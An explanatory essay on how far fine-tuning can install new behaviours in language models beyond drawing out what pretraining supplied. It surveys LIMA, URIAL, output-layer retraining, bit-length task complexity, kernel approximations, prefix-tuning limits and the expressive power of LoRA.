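# The limits of fine-tuning as an alignment technique: which behaviours can be built from what a model learned in pretraining

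## What is fine-tuning, and what would it mean to install a behaviour?

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned, from an enormous body of text, to predict how a document continues. It uses far less data, which developers choose to make the model behave in a particular way. AI companies rely on it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. It is one of the standard techniques of alignment, the wider project of making AI systems act as people intend.

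What fine-tuning can do may depend on what the model learned in pretraining. A developer who wants an honest assistant may be drawing out something the model already learned, or asking for something new.

### Pretraining, activations and features

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The result depends on adjustable numbers called weights, most of which sit in large matrices. In pretraining, a computer runs the model on many passages of text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts each weight slightly to make that token more probable. *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that the leading models have more than a trillion weights and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens. A model that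 has been pretrained but not yet trained to behave as an assistant is called a base model.

To predict text well, a model has to learn more than word order. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that poses the problem 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. Only a model with some working procedure for long multiplication will reliably continue that page correctly. Stories also require more than word order, because the next line often depends on what one character wants and what another does not know. The model learns these procedures in training rather than having them written in by hand, and they exist only as patterns in its weights. Researchers look for them by examining what the weights do to particular inputs.

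Activations are the intermediate results of a model's calculation. At each stage, the model computes a new list of numbers for each token, often several thousand numbers long. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with the input. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in these lists, often as a direction. Suppose h is the list of activations for one token and v is another list of the same length. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products gives v·h, the amount of v in h. If v·h is high on French text and low on everything else, v is a feature for French.

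A concept, or abstraction, is a general category that the model can represent and use across many contexts, such as "the user is mistaken". A user might get the date of a battle wrong, add numbers incorrectly or misremember a law. Descriptions of these mistakes have almost no words in common, so a model that represents them all in the same way has learned more than vocabulary. Alignment depends heavily on such concepts.

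### From base model to assistant

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example prompts, each with the response that the model should give. The model assigns a response y to a prompt x with probability p(y | x), which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss

L = −Σ log p(y | x),

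where the sum runs over all the pairs in the data. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the same objective without the minus sign, as a quantity to maximise. To take a small case, say the desired response is two tokens long and the base model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. The response then has probability 0.05 and adds about 3.0 to the loss (with natural logarithms). If training raises the two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8, the response has probability 0.72 and adds only about 0.33.

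The loss covers only the prompts in the training set. Many different settings of the weights would give the same low loss, so the model's behaviour on any other prompt depends on how the weights happened to move during training. Much of the trouble with fine-tuning comes from this lack of direct control over behaviour outside the training set.

Pretraining lowers the same kind of loss as fine-tuning, but over whole documents. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) therefore treat pretraining and fine-tuning as the same process of updating weights, with very different amounts of data.

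Two other methods often follow SFT. Preference training takes two responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model generate its own responses, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Post-training means all training after pretraining, including SFT.

The Allen Institute for AI published every training stage of its Olmo 3 models, which gives an idea of how much smaller post-training is than pretraining. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-training on 100 billion tokens of selected text before post-training. For the larger model, these stages and a short one for long documents took about 47 days. Post-training took about nine days, including time spent trying out settings. *Operationalising the Superficial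 Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the pretraining total. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe but leaves out RL, lists 2.1 million SFT examples, about 300,000 of them from a collection of chat conversations, followed by 150,000 pairs of accepted and rejected responses.

The stages of training are not cleanly separated. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning in the mid-training data to prepare the model for post-training. An Olmo 3 base model has therefore already been trained on the kind of text an assistant produces. If such a model is easy to fine-tune, this may be partly due to that data and not only to ordinary web text.

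### LoRA and the size of an update

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which for a large model takes a great deal of memory. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small set of weights and leaves the rest fixed. The commonest method of this kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu and colleagues introduced. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W alone and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

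W′ = W + BA.

In practice engineers also multiply BA by a constant. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the model that pretraining produced.

Take a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and a rank of 8, the sizes that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses as an illustration. B then has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and training adjusts

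8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536

numbers. W itself has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216. LoRA trains one number for every 256 in the full matrix, or 0.39%.

The restriction is on the shape of the change as well as on the count. When the new matrix acts on a list of activations x, the added part is BAx. A reduces the 4,096 entries of x to eight numbers, and B spreads those eight back over 4,096. Whatever x is, the change in the output is some mixture of the same eight directions, where an unrestricted update could use all 4,096. (A LoRA normally covers many matrices, so the limit of eight holds for each matrix and not for the model as a whole.)

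Eight directions may be enough to make more use of a feature that the model already has. But Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to suit every task. They thought that retraining the whole model could certainly do better if the new task were in a different language from the one the model had learned in pretraining. Theorists have since proved results about how much a low-rank change can express.

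### The claim, weak and strong

The claim under examination is that fine-tuning mostly recombines what the model learned in pretraining. This is roughly the superficial alignment hypothesis, a version of which Zhao and colleagues describe as a dominant view of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The word "recombines" is vague, so a more exact description would help.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, propose that pretraining gives a model a range of characters it can simulate, some more probable than others. Each fine-tuning pair of a prompt x and a response y is then evidence about which character the assistant is. It raises the probability of characters who would answer x with y and lowers the probability of the rest. This is Bayesian updating, in which a hypothesis that starts with zero probability never gains any. Taken strictly, the account implies that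 no amount of fine-tuning could produce a character whose traits pretraining had left out altogether.

Its proponents read it less strictly. In their fuller statement of the persona selection model, they allow that post-training can teach new capabilities, such as the syntax Anthropic's models use to call software tools. No character in the pretraining text knows that syntax, and the model learns it in post-training.

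The claim that most of the behaviours developers ask for need little new material is weaker than the claim that fine-tuning cannot teach a model anything new, and evidence for the first does very little to support the second. If a small set of examples makes a model polite, then the model had already learned most of what politeness requires in pretraining. That result doesn't show whether fine-tuning can teach a behaviour for which pretraining provided much less.

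The strong claim, that fine-tuning cannot even in principle add anything new to what a model learned in pretraining, is hard to believe. SFT minimises the same kind of loss as pretraining, by the same method, so with enough data, enough steps and every weight free to change, it becomes more pretraining. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) also proves that fine-tuning can add a feature absent from pretraining while keeping the old ones intact. A two-layer network is very different from a language model, but one counterexample is enough to disprove a claim of impossibility in principle.

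The remaining claim is that fine-tuning may be unable to build some material with the amounts of data and sizes of update that developers actually use. That could easily be true of some kinds of material and false of others. For example, a new syntax might take less data and smaller updates to teach than a concept that has to work in every conversation.

### When is a behaviour installed?

Eliciting a behaviour means making a model use something it already learned. Installing a behaviour means making the model show it reliably in new situations, whether or not the model had already learned what the behaviour requires. So elicitation can be a way of installing a behaviour, and often the one that needs the least training. But people who report that fine-tuning "worked" do not always mean that the model shows the behaviour reliably in new situations.

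Suppose a developer wants an assistant that corrects false premises instead of playing along with them, and trains a model on 5,000 questions paired with the corrections it should give. At a minimum, the model should produce those corrections when asked the same 5,000 questions. This is a weak requirement, because a large model could meet it by memorising the answers without understanding what makes a premise false.

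Getting the behaviour in new situations is much harder. A user might write in Portuguese, introduce the false premise in the twelfth message, or repeat it angrily after the first correction. There is no natural point at which a situation becomes new enough, so anyone who says a behaviour is installed should say for what range of situations. A correction rate on fresh questions from the same source as the training set covers a fairly narrow range.

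A behaviour may also be lost in further training. Olmo 3's assistants go through SFT, preference training and RL in turn, so anything that SFT adds has to survive two more stages before release. Customers may then fine-tune the model again on their own data. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities through later training "catastrophic forgetting", and Zhao and colleagues count it among the risks of SFT. Even a behaviour that applies broadly may not last. An assistant might correct false premises in every language at release and stop doing so after a customer trains it on sales transcripts. In that case the model clearly had the material for the behaviour before the customer's training.

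### Four explanations of a failure

Suppose a pharmacy chain fine-tunes an assistant to warn customers about medicines that are dangerous to take together. After training, a customer mentions one such pair, and the assistant gives no warning.

The material may be missing. For example, one of the medicines may have come on sale after the developers collected the pretraining text, with no fine-tuning example mentioning it. The model would have learned how to phrase a warning, but nothing in its weights would connect this medicine with any danger. The model is missing a fact in this case, but it could also be missing a skill or a concept. Those gaps are harder to spot because nobody can search the training text for a concept by name.

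The model may instead have the parts of a behaviour but never combine them. For example, when asked, it may correctly tell customers that a certain branded painkiller contains ibuprofen, and warn them about taking ibuprofen with blood thinners, yet give no warning when someone on blood thinners asks about the branded painkiller. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) calls the simple skills that make up a more complex one "primitives", and distinguishes tasks for which a model lacks the primitives from those for which it has them but cannot combine them.

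The model may also have everything it needs, but the data may not single out the intended behaviour. Suppose that in every training example with a warning, the customer had asked whether the medicines were safe. The examples then fit both "warn whenever the combination is dangerous" and "warn when the combination is dangerous and the customer asks about safety", and the loss is the same under both rules. When a customer mentions blood thinners in passing and asks where to find the ibuprofen, a model that learned the second rule will give directions without a warning.

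The update may also have been too small or too short. Suppose the chain wants the assistant to learn 50,000 interactions from a reference book, and an engineer trains a rank-1 LoRA for an afternoon to save money. The examples are clear and complete, but the LoRA's two thin matrices cannot hold them all, or training stops while the loss is still falling. Thinking Machines describes the first problem as a slowdown in which a LoRA that has run out of capacity learns less efficiently than full fine-tuning after some number of steps, which depends on the rank.

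The remedy depends on the explanation: documents about the new medicine, examples that join the two steps, examples in which customers do not ask about safety, or a higher rank or longer run. Trying a remedy can also help identify the cause, but only imperfectly, because a larger and more varied dataset may reduce several problems at once.

A failure caused by too small an update is especially hard to distinguish from one caused by missing material, because building a concept takes a larger update than using one the model already has. If a rank-8 LoRA fails and full fine-tuning succeeds, an engineer can tell that the smaller update was not enough, but not whether the model had the concept before fine-tuning.

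It is harder to show that a model lacks a skill than to show that it has one. Qu warns that a model can fail a test for a skill and still have the skill. The tester may have split the task into the wrong parts, given too little help with the surrounding steps, or tested the skill in a context where the model does not use it. Repeated sampling has a similar limit, because no finite number of attempts can distinguish an answer with zero probability from a very rare one. Researchers can be most confident that a skill is absent when they have kept the relevant material out of the pretraining data themselves, but few have enough control over pretraining to do this.

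## How much does fine-tuning have to add to a pretrained model?

By 2023, developers commonly fine-tuned assistants on datasets with millions of examples. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether 1,000 would be enough. They fine-tuned a base model from Meta with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts paired with responses, and used no preference training or reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from online forums and the how-to site wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

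Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time, and as good as Google's Bard's or better 58% of the time. LIMA also tended to beat the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues explained these results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, under which a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use when responding to people.

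The best evidence in "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" may be a small test of conversation. None of LIMA's 1,000 fine-tuning examples had more than one exchange, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten live conversations. After the researchers added 30 example dialogues and trained again, it failed on 1 of 46 turns. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach a model how conversation works, so it had probably learned that in pretraining.

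Fine-tuning was less successful at teaching LIMA to refuse harmful requests. The training set had only 13 examples of full or partial refusal. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When one user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet, LIMA recommended a drug and began to explain the dosage. The model may have lacked a concept needed to identify the harm, or 13 examples may have been too few.

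### Alignment with a prompt alone

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used a prompt instead of fine-tuning, leaving the pretrained weights unchanged. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011-token text before every question. The text describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three sample questions with well-structured answers. In one sample, the user asks how to torture a friend who stole some money, and the assistant declines and suggests something better.

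GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with the URIAL prompt, while Mistral's fine-tuned version averaged 4.44. Llama-2-7B did slightly worse with the prompt (4.33) than after Meta's full post-training (4.47). Llama-2-7B's safety score rose from 1.57 with a bare question to 4.29 with three examples in the prompt and 4.97 with eight.

These results are better evidence about pretraining than LIMA's, because a prompt cannot change the weights. The model can use only what it learned in pretraining and the prompt's page and a half or so of text.

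Lin and colleagues also measured how much post-training changes a model's choice of words. They took a response from the chat version of Llama-2-7B and, at each position, gave the base model the question and the response so far. The chat model's next token was the base model's most probable one 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", along with words that begin refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry".

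The 77.7% can overstate what the base model would do on its own. The base model sees everything the chat model has written up to that point, so it gets credit for continuing a refusal that it might never have started. If someone asks for help with a burglary, starting the reply with "Sure" instead of "Sorry" changes only one token, but that token largely determines whether the model helps. The comparison still shows that the base model can write most of the refusal once it has the first few words.

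Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned base models with LoRA. The changes were concentrated at the beginnings of sentences, and increasing the training set from 1,000 examples to 326,000 did not significantly improve the answers. Full fine-tuning changed more of the text and made it less accurate. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that training on such datasets adds no knowledge or skill, but they warn against applying this to fine-tuning in general, since developers can choose data meant to teach something.

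### Mathematics keeps improving with more data

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ratings of chat answers, which can be misleading. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) compared two copies of Llama-3-8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as the judge, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's answers 0.24% of the time.

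When they scored answers for correctness, performance kept rising with more data. In mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer, it roughly followed a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b),

where P is performance, D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. If 1/b were 0.1, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply performance by 10^0.1, or about 1.26. (The law has to break down eventually, because accuracy cannot go above 100%.) Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while errors of reasoning kept falling.

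Raghavendra and colleagues take the rising curve as a sign that models do not learn all their capabilities in pretraining. They also acknowledge that a model may be learning to apply reasoning it already has, which would explain the curve equally well.

Another of their experiments shows how hard it is to separate the two. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended, and the base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. After they trained it to answer multi-step questions, using data with no information about those events, its score rose to 32%. That training could not have taught the model the news, so the gain must have come from better use of what it already knew, or from better guessing. When they then taught the events to both models, the one with the extra training made better use of them than the base model did.

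### Retraining only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from substance by limiting which part of the model could change. In its last step, a language model multiplies the final list of activations h by a matrix W to get a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues left everything before that step unchanged, replaced W with W + ΔW, and trained ΔW to make the base model's next-token probabilities match those of the finished chat model. They call whatever ΔW can reproduce superficial, because the model still processes the text exactly as before.

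The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B. The harm score rates answers to harmful questions, and lower is better. The last column gives the share of answers that were both true and informative on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | Harm score | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 3.84 | 34% |
| Base model with the URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 1.29 | 41% |
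| Fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 4.63 | 42% |
| Output layer retrained | 14.0% | 1.00 | 66% |
| Meta's chat model | 23.0% | 1.00 | 68% |

The new output layer matched the chat model on harm and nearly matched it on truthfulness, but it recovered only about half of the gain in mathematics. In one problem about the price of pastries, the base model with the new layer set out the right steps but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894, while the chat model correctly got 694. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely superficial for safety, but that reasoning needs deeper changes. Truthfulness may need them too in larger models, since with Llama-2-13B the new layer reached only 55%, against 71% for the chat model.

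The harm scores also help to explain LIMA's poor record on restraint. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on LIMA's examples made it more harmful than the base model, probably because it learned to be helpful from nearly a thousand examples and to refuse from 13. But the same base model became much safer with a prompt, and safer still with a new output layer. So it already had what it needed to refuse plainly harmful requests, and LIMA's data failed to bring it out. (A model that refused everything would also score 1.00, so the harm score alone doesn't show how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones.)

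The conclusion about reasoning is weaker. A model may have a skill that changing only its last layer can't bring out. Zhao and colleagues found that training only the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA gave 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% for LoRA on all layers. If the choice of layers matters that much, a poor result from training only the output layer is weak evidence about what the rest of the model has learned.

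### Measuring the addition in bits

The question is hard to answer partly because "knowledge", "capabilities" and "superficial" can mean many things. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues replace these words with a length in bits.

They define a task T as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution p over the inputs, and a function S(x, y) that scores output y for input x. In school mathematics, x is a problem, p gives the chance of meeting each problem, and S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A computer program P has the average score

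score(P) = E[S(x, P(x))], with x drawn from p.

The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

A program that solves 90% of school maths problems from scratch would have to be very long, since it would need to read English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. Now suppose the program can also use a language model with weights θ, and that those weights don't count towards its length. Writing P_θ for a program with this access,

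C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

The difference is the information that the model holds about the task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

If the shortest program for a task took a billion bits without the model and 5,000 bits with it, the model would supply all but 5,000 of the billion bits. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that, for many useful tasks, the length without the model, C(T_δ), is large and the length with it, C(T_δ | θ), is small. The researchers don't set a threshold for "small", but plot the best performance they can reach at each program length.

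Nobody can compute these shortest lengths exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper bound. The researchers build programs in three ways. They count the bits in each program's short Python script and in any data or weights it needs, but exclude standard software libraries.

- A program can contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them when it runs. The model itself compresses the examples, at a cost of −log₂ q bits for a token to which it gives probability q. A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 costs ten. Examples that the model finds predictable therefore take up very little space.
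- A program can contain a trained LoRA. Each number in it normally takes 16 bits, so a LoRA of 65,536 numbers takes about a million bits. A variant called Bayesian-LoRA also learns how many bits to spend on each number.
- A program can contain a prompt, which the model compresses in the same way as training examples.

Measured in bits, LIMA's thousand examples, LoRA's small matrices and URIAL's prompt are three ways of looking for a short program, though they had seemed to be separate arguments for the hypothesis. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, training examples at medium lengths, and LoRAs at the longest.

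### How short the programs are

The researchers tested the 7 and 32 billion weight versions of Olmo 3, and SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights. They used each model as it was at the end of its first stage of pretraining, so the instructions that Olmo 3's developers added in mid-training cannot explain the results.

Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K test problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about half a kilobyte, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. The Python script alone accounts for at least roughly 3,000 of those bits, so very little of the program concerns mathematics. A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones did not do substantially better. In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a human translation.

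Half a kilobyte cannot hold instructions for reading English and solving word problems. Nearly all of that ability must have come from the pretrained weights, and the same methods barely worked without pretraining. Olmo3-7B's best result on GSM8K was 67.6% with pretrained weights and 1.1% with random ones.

The researchers then compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions. After pretraining alone, Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, and SmolLM3 needed one of about 5 × 10^10 bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved either model's score. The best scores also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3, but the program length changed far more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this to mean that post-training makes what the model learned in pretraining accessible.

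They also answer both objections. The finding by Raghavendra and colleagues that accuracy keeps rising with more data doesn't contradict a definition that includes the target accuracy δ, because a higher target can require more information. A short program may be enough to reach 72% but far too short to reach 95%. On Olmo3-7B, retraining the output layer produced long programs with poor accuracy, while other methods did better with fewer bits.

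### Can these lengths show that something is missing?

The short programs are good evidence that a model already has most of what a task requires, but the long ones are harder to interpret because a shorter program may exist that nobody has found.

SmolLM3's 6.2-gigabyte program is a complete new copy of the model after full fine-tuning, with three billion weights at 16 bits each, or about 5 × 10^10 bits. But the GSM8K training data behind that copy compresses to only about 3 × 10^7 bits. A program that contained the data and repeated the training run should produce the same weights at less than a thousandth of the length. The 6.2 gigabytes therefore can't measure how much mathematics SmolLM3 was missing. In an appendix, the researchers describe a failed attempt to find shorter programs by combining training examples with a few adjustable weights. They can't tell whether their programs were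 already close to the shortest possible or the method was poor.

The fall in program length after post-training has another explanation. Post-training for both Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 included training data for GSM8K and the instruction-following test, which in effect put part of the program into the weights, where its length no longer counts. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the fall, so they also ran the comparison on two other tasks. But for mathematics and instruction following, we can't tell from the fall how much post-training drew out of the pretrained model and how much it added.

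Even a very short program can supply something the model lacked. If the pharmacy assistant has never come across a new medicine, one sentence in the prompt could supply the fact that it is dangerous with blood thinners. That sentence might take about a hundred bits. A program of 5,000 bits shows only that the missing material, together with everything else the program had to specify, fits into 5,000 bits.

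The shortest known program for a behaviour may be long for several reasons. The model may lack a skill or a large body of facts, which the program then has to provide. The task may involve a lot of arbitrary detail, such as a company's 50,000 product codes. Or a much shorter program may exist that fine-tuning and prompting have failed to find. If a model already had a million concepts and a behaviour required only picking out the right one, 20 bits would be enough to identify it, since 2^20 is just over a million. But a developer would have to know how to specify that concept to the model, and a program's length doesn't measure the work of finding it. Producing a compact LoRA, for example, can take training on hundreds of thousands of examples.

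The researchers didn't test honesty or restraint either. The closest evidence on restraint comes from Lin and colleagues, whose eight-example prompt raised Llama-2-7B's safety score from 1.57 to 4.97 out of 5. The prompt is 2,026 tokens long, and Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token takes at most 15 bits and the whole prompt takes about 30,000 bits even without compression. Refusing obviously harmful requests therefore seems to require little added information. That result doesn't show how much is needed to recognise a request like the one about the neighbour's dog, where the user never mentions wanting to do harm.

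Honesty is harder to put into these terms because someone has to specify the distribution p and the scoring function S. TruthfulQA scores whether an answer is true, but a model can give a false answer in good faith or a true one by luck, so a scoring function for honesty would also have to account for what the model had reason to believe. And because the score is an average over p, a model that lies in one conversation in a thousand could still reach 99.9%.

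If someone found that honesty took a very long program, the next step would be to vary the pretraining and keep the search for programs the same. Suppose only one of two otherwise identical models had seen many examples of people admitting mistakes, and the search found a program of 10^4 bits for that model and 10^7 bits for the other. This difference would be much better evidence that the second model's pretraining lacked material needed for honesty than the 10^7 bits alone.

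## What can a small change to the weights express?

Suppose a model receives two inputs, x1 and x2, each either +1 or −1, and has to output their product. The right answer is +1 when the inputs match and −1 when they differ. Suppose also that pretraining has given the model two features, x1 and x2 themselves, and that fine-tuning can change only how the output weighs them:

f = a·x1 + b·x2 + d.

If all four combinations of inputs are equally common, the mean squared error is

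E[(x1x2 − a·x1 − b·x2 − d)²] = 1 + a² + b² + d²,

because the cross terms average to zero. The error is lowest when a, b and d are all zero, which means answering zero every time, and even then it is 1. More data or longer training would not help. But if the model also had the product x1x2 as a feature, a weight of 1 on that feature would solve the task exactly.

This looks like a clear case of missing material, but it depends on freezing everything before the output.

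### Training an earlier layer

Give the same model a third feature, h = z + z², where z = x1 + c·x2 and pretraining has left the weight c at zero. Since x1² is always 1, h equals x1 + 1, which tells the output nothing it couldn't get from x1. Now change c to 0.1:

h = x1 + 0.1·x2 + 1.01 + 0.2·x1x2.

The product now appears in h, and the output layer can isolate it exactly:

5h − 5·x1 − 0.5·x2 − 5.05 = x1x2.

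No feature in the pretrained model carried any information about the product, yet a small change to one earlier weight was enough to create one that did. For a small change Δ to a model's weights θ, a standard approximation describes what happens in general:

f(x; θ+Δ) ≈ f(x; θ) + ∇f(x; θ)·Δ.

The gradient ∇f has one entry per weight, the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Each entry depends on the input x, so it behaves like a feature, and Δ sets how much of each to add. The entries for final-layer weights are the model's ordinary features, but those for earlier weights can be new ones. In the example, the rate at which h changes with c at c = 0 is x2 + 2·x1x2, which contains the product x1x2.

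What "recombining features" means depends on which weights are trained and how far they move. Training only the final layer can combine the few thousand features that the earlier layers already compute. If every weight is trained, the update can combine as many gradient entries as the model has weights, as long as the linear approximation holds. LoRA also changes the earlier layers, but only through a few directions in each weight matrix. Larger changes can take the model beyond the approximation, and the gradients then change during training, which builds new features.

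Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested how often the approximation describes real fine-tuning. They measured the similarity of two inputs by multiplying their gradients together:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

In the simplest form of training, one step on the example x′ changes the output for x in proportion to a function K(x, x′), called a kernel. If the gradients stay roughly fixed during training, the pretrained weights alone determine how training on each example will affect the output for every other input.

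The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. On 12 of them, a predictor built only from the pretrained model's gradients did about as well as fine-tuning. On 8 of those 12, training also matched the approximation behind the predictor, by thresholds the researchers chose by hand. With 64 examples per label, the predictor scored 89.2% on one sentiment task, where fine-tuning scored 89.7%. On a task of sorting questions by type, the predictor scored 77.8% and fine-tuning scored 93.2%.

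Malladi and colleagues suspect that the prompt for the question task, a bare colon, gave the model too little indication of what to do. Their theorem also assumes that the task is close to pretraining, so that an ideally large pretrained model would already solve it when given a suitable prompt. The kernel account is therefore well supported for short fine-tuning on tasks that a model can nearly do already, but much less informative about behaviours further from pretraining. A good fit also doesn't show that the model already had the concept, since the gradient in the product example contained x1x2 when no feature did.

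### Why a prefix is weaker than a change to the weights

A prompt leaves the weights alone, and so does prefix-tuning, which trains lists of numbers and inserts them before the user's text at every layer. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, proved a limit on both. The limit concerns attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. For each token i, an attention head gives every available token j a score s_ij and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

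A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_r exp(s_ir).

The head then adds up information from the tokens in those shares. A trained prefix has its own score, which adds a term to the bottom of the fraction but leaves the scores between the user's tokens unchanged. If the prefix takes a share α, every other share shrinks to

A′_ij = (1 − α)·A_ij.

Suppose an attention head gives three words 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention. If a prefix takes half of the attention, the words get 30%, 15% and 5%. The first word still gets twice as much as the second, and no prefix can change that. A one-token prefix can only mix the head's usual output with a fixed vector. Fine-tuning can change how the head calculates its scores, so it can give the third word the most attention.

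Petrov and colleagues trained a tiny model to sort digits in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning scored 0%. The model's one attention head attended to the smallest digits first, and a prefix could not make it attend to the largest first.

Prefixes did much better when the model had already learned the parts of a task. The researchers pretrained another model on four tasks: sorting digits in ascending or descending order, and adding one or two to every digit. With a prefix, the model could perform any one of the four with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper model with the same pretraining, a prefix also got the model to sort the digits and then add one, a combination it had never seen, with 93% accuracy. But prefix-tuning reached only 1% accuracy on a task that required counting, in which the model had to replace each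 digit with the number of times it occurred.

A four-layer model fine-tuned with a rank-1 LoRA reached 92% accuracy on the counting task, compared with 0% for a prefix with the same number of trained values. The model therefore learned, from a small update to its weights, a skill that none of its four pretraining tasks had required. The number of trained values can't explain why the prefix failed.

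The proof holds within one layer, for fixed inputs to that layer. A prefix changes the layer's output, so it can indirectly change attention in later layers, though less flexibly than fine-tuning can. These models were also very small, and a large model has many more skills for a prefix to combine. Other theorists have reached similar conclusions using different methods. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, for some one-layer transformers with fixed weights, no trained prompt can make the model memorise a particular pair of examples. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat a prompted model as a Bayesian predictor and find tasks on which even the best prompt fails and the weights have to be changed.

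Petrov and colleagues suggest that if prefix-tuning fails on a task, the model probably lacks one of the skills involved. That seems a reasonable first guess, but fine-tuning may still succeed on the same task.

### How high a rank is enough?

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, studied what rank LoRA needs to turn one network into another. They began with a network that multiplies its input by L matrices in turn. If LoRA changes each matrix by rank R, the product of the matrices can change by rank R × L.

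For ordinary layered networks of equal width, they proved that LoRA can match a shallower target exactly if

R ≥ width × (depth of target / depth of pretrained network).

With LoRA updates of rank 128, a network with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers could match any one-layer network of the same width. A rank of half the width is enough to turn one transformer into another of the same size. For a width of 4,096, that rank is 2,048, and LoRA then trains 2,048 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 16,777,216 numbers for each square matrix, as many as the matrix contains. This guarantee therefore doesn't help an engineer who wants a rank of 8. The required rank is lower when the pretrained network is close to the target, because it depends on the rank of the difference between their matrices.

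The theorem for layered networks also covers networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. LoRA can turn such a network into the target by training about twice as many parameters as the target contains. So in principle LoRA can do more than bring out what pretraining put in, because a large enough LoRA has room for a whole new network. Final-layer training is much weaker. Zeng and Lee proved that if the first layer of a random network stays frozen, retraining all the later layers cannot make it match even a one-layer target.

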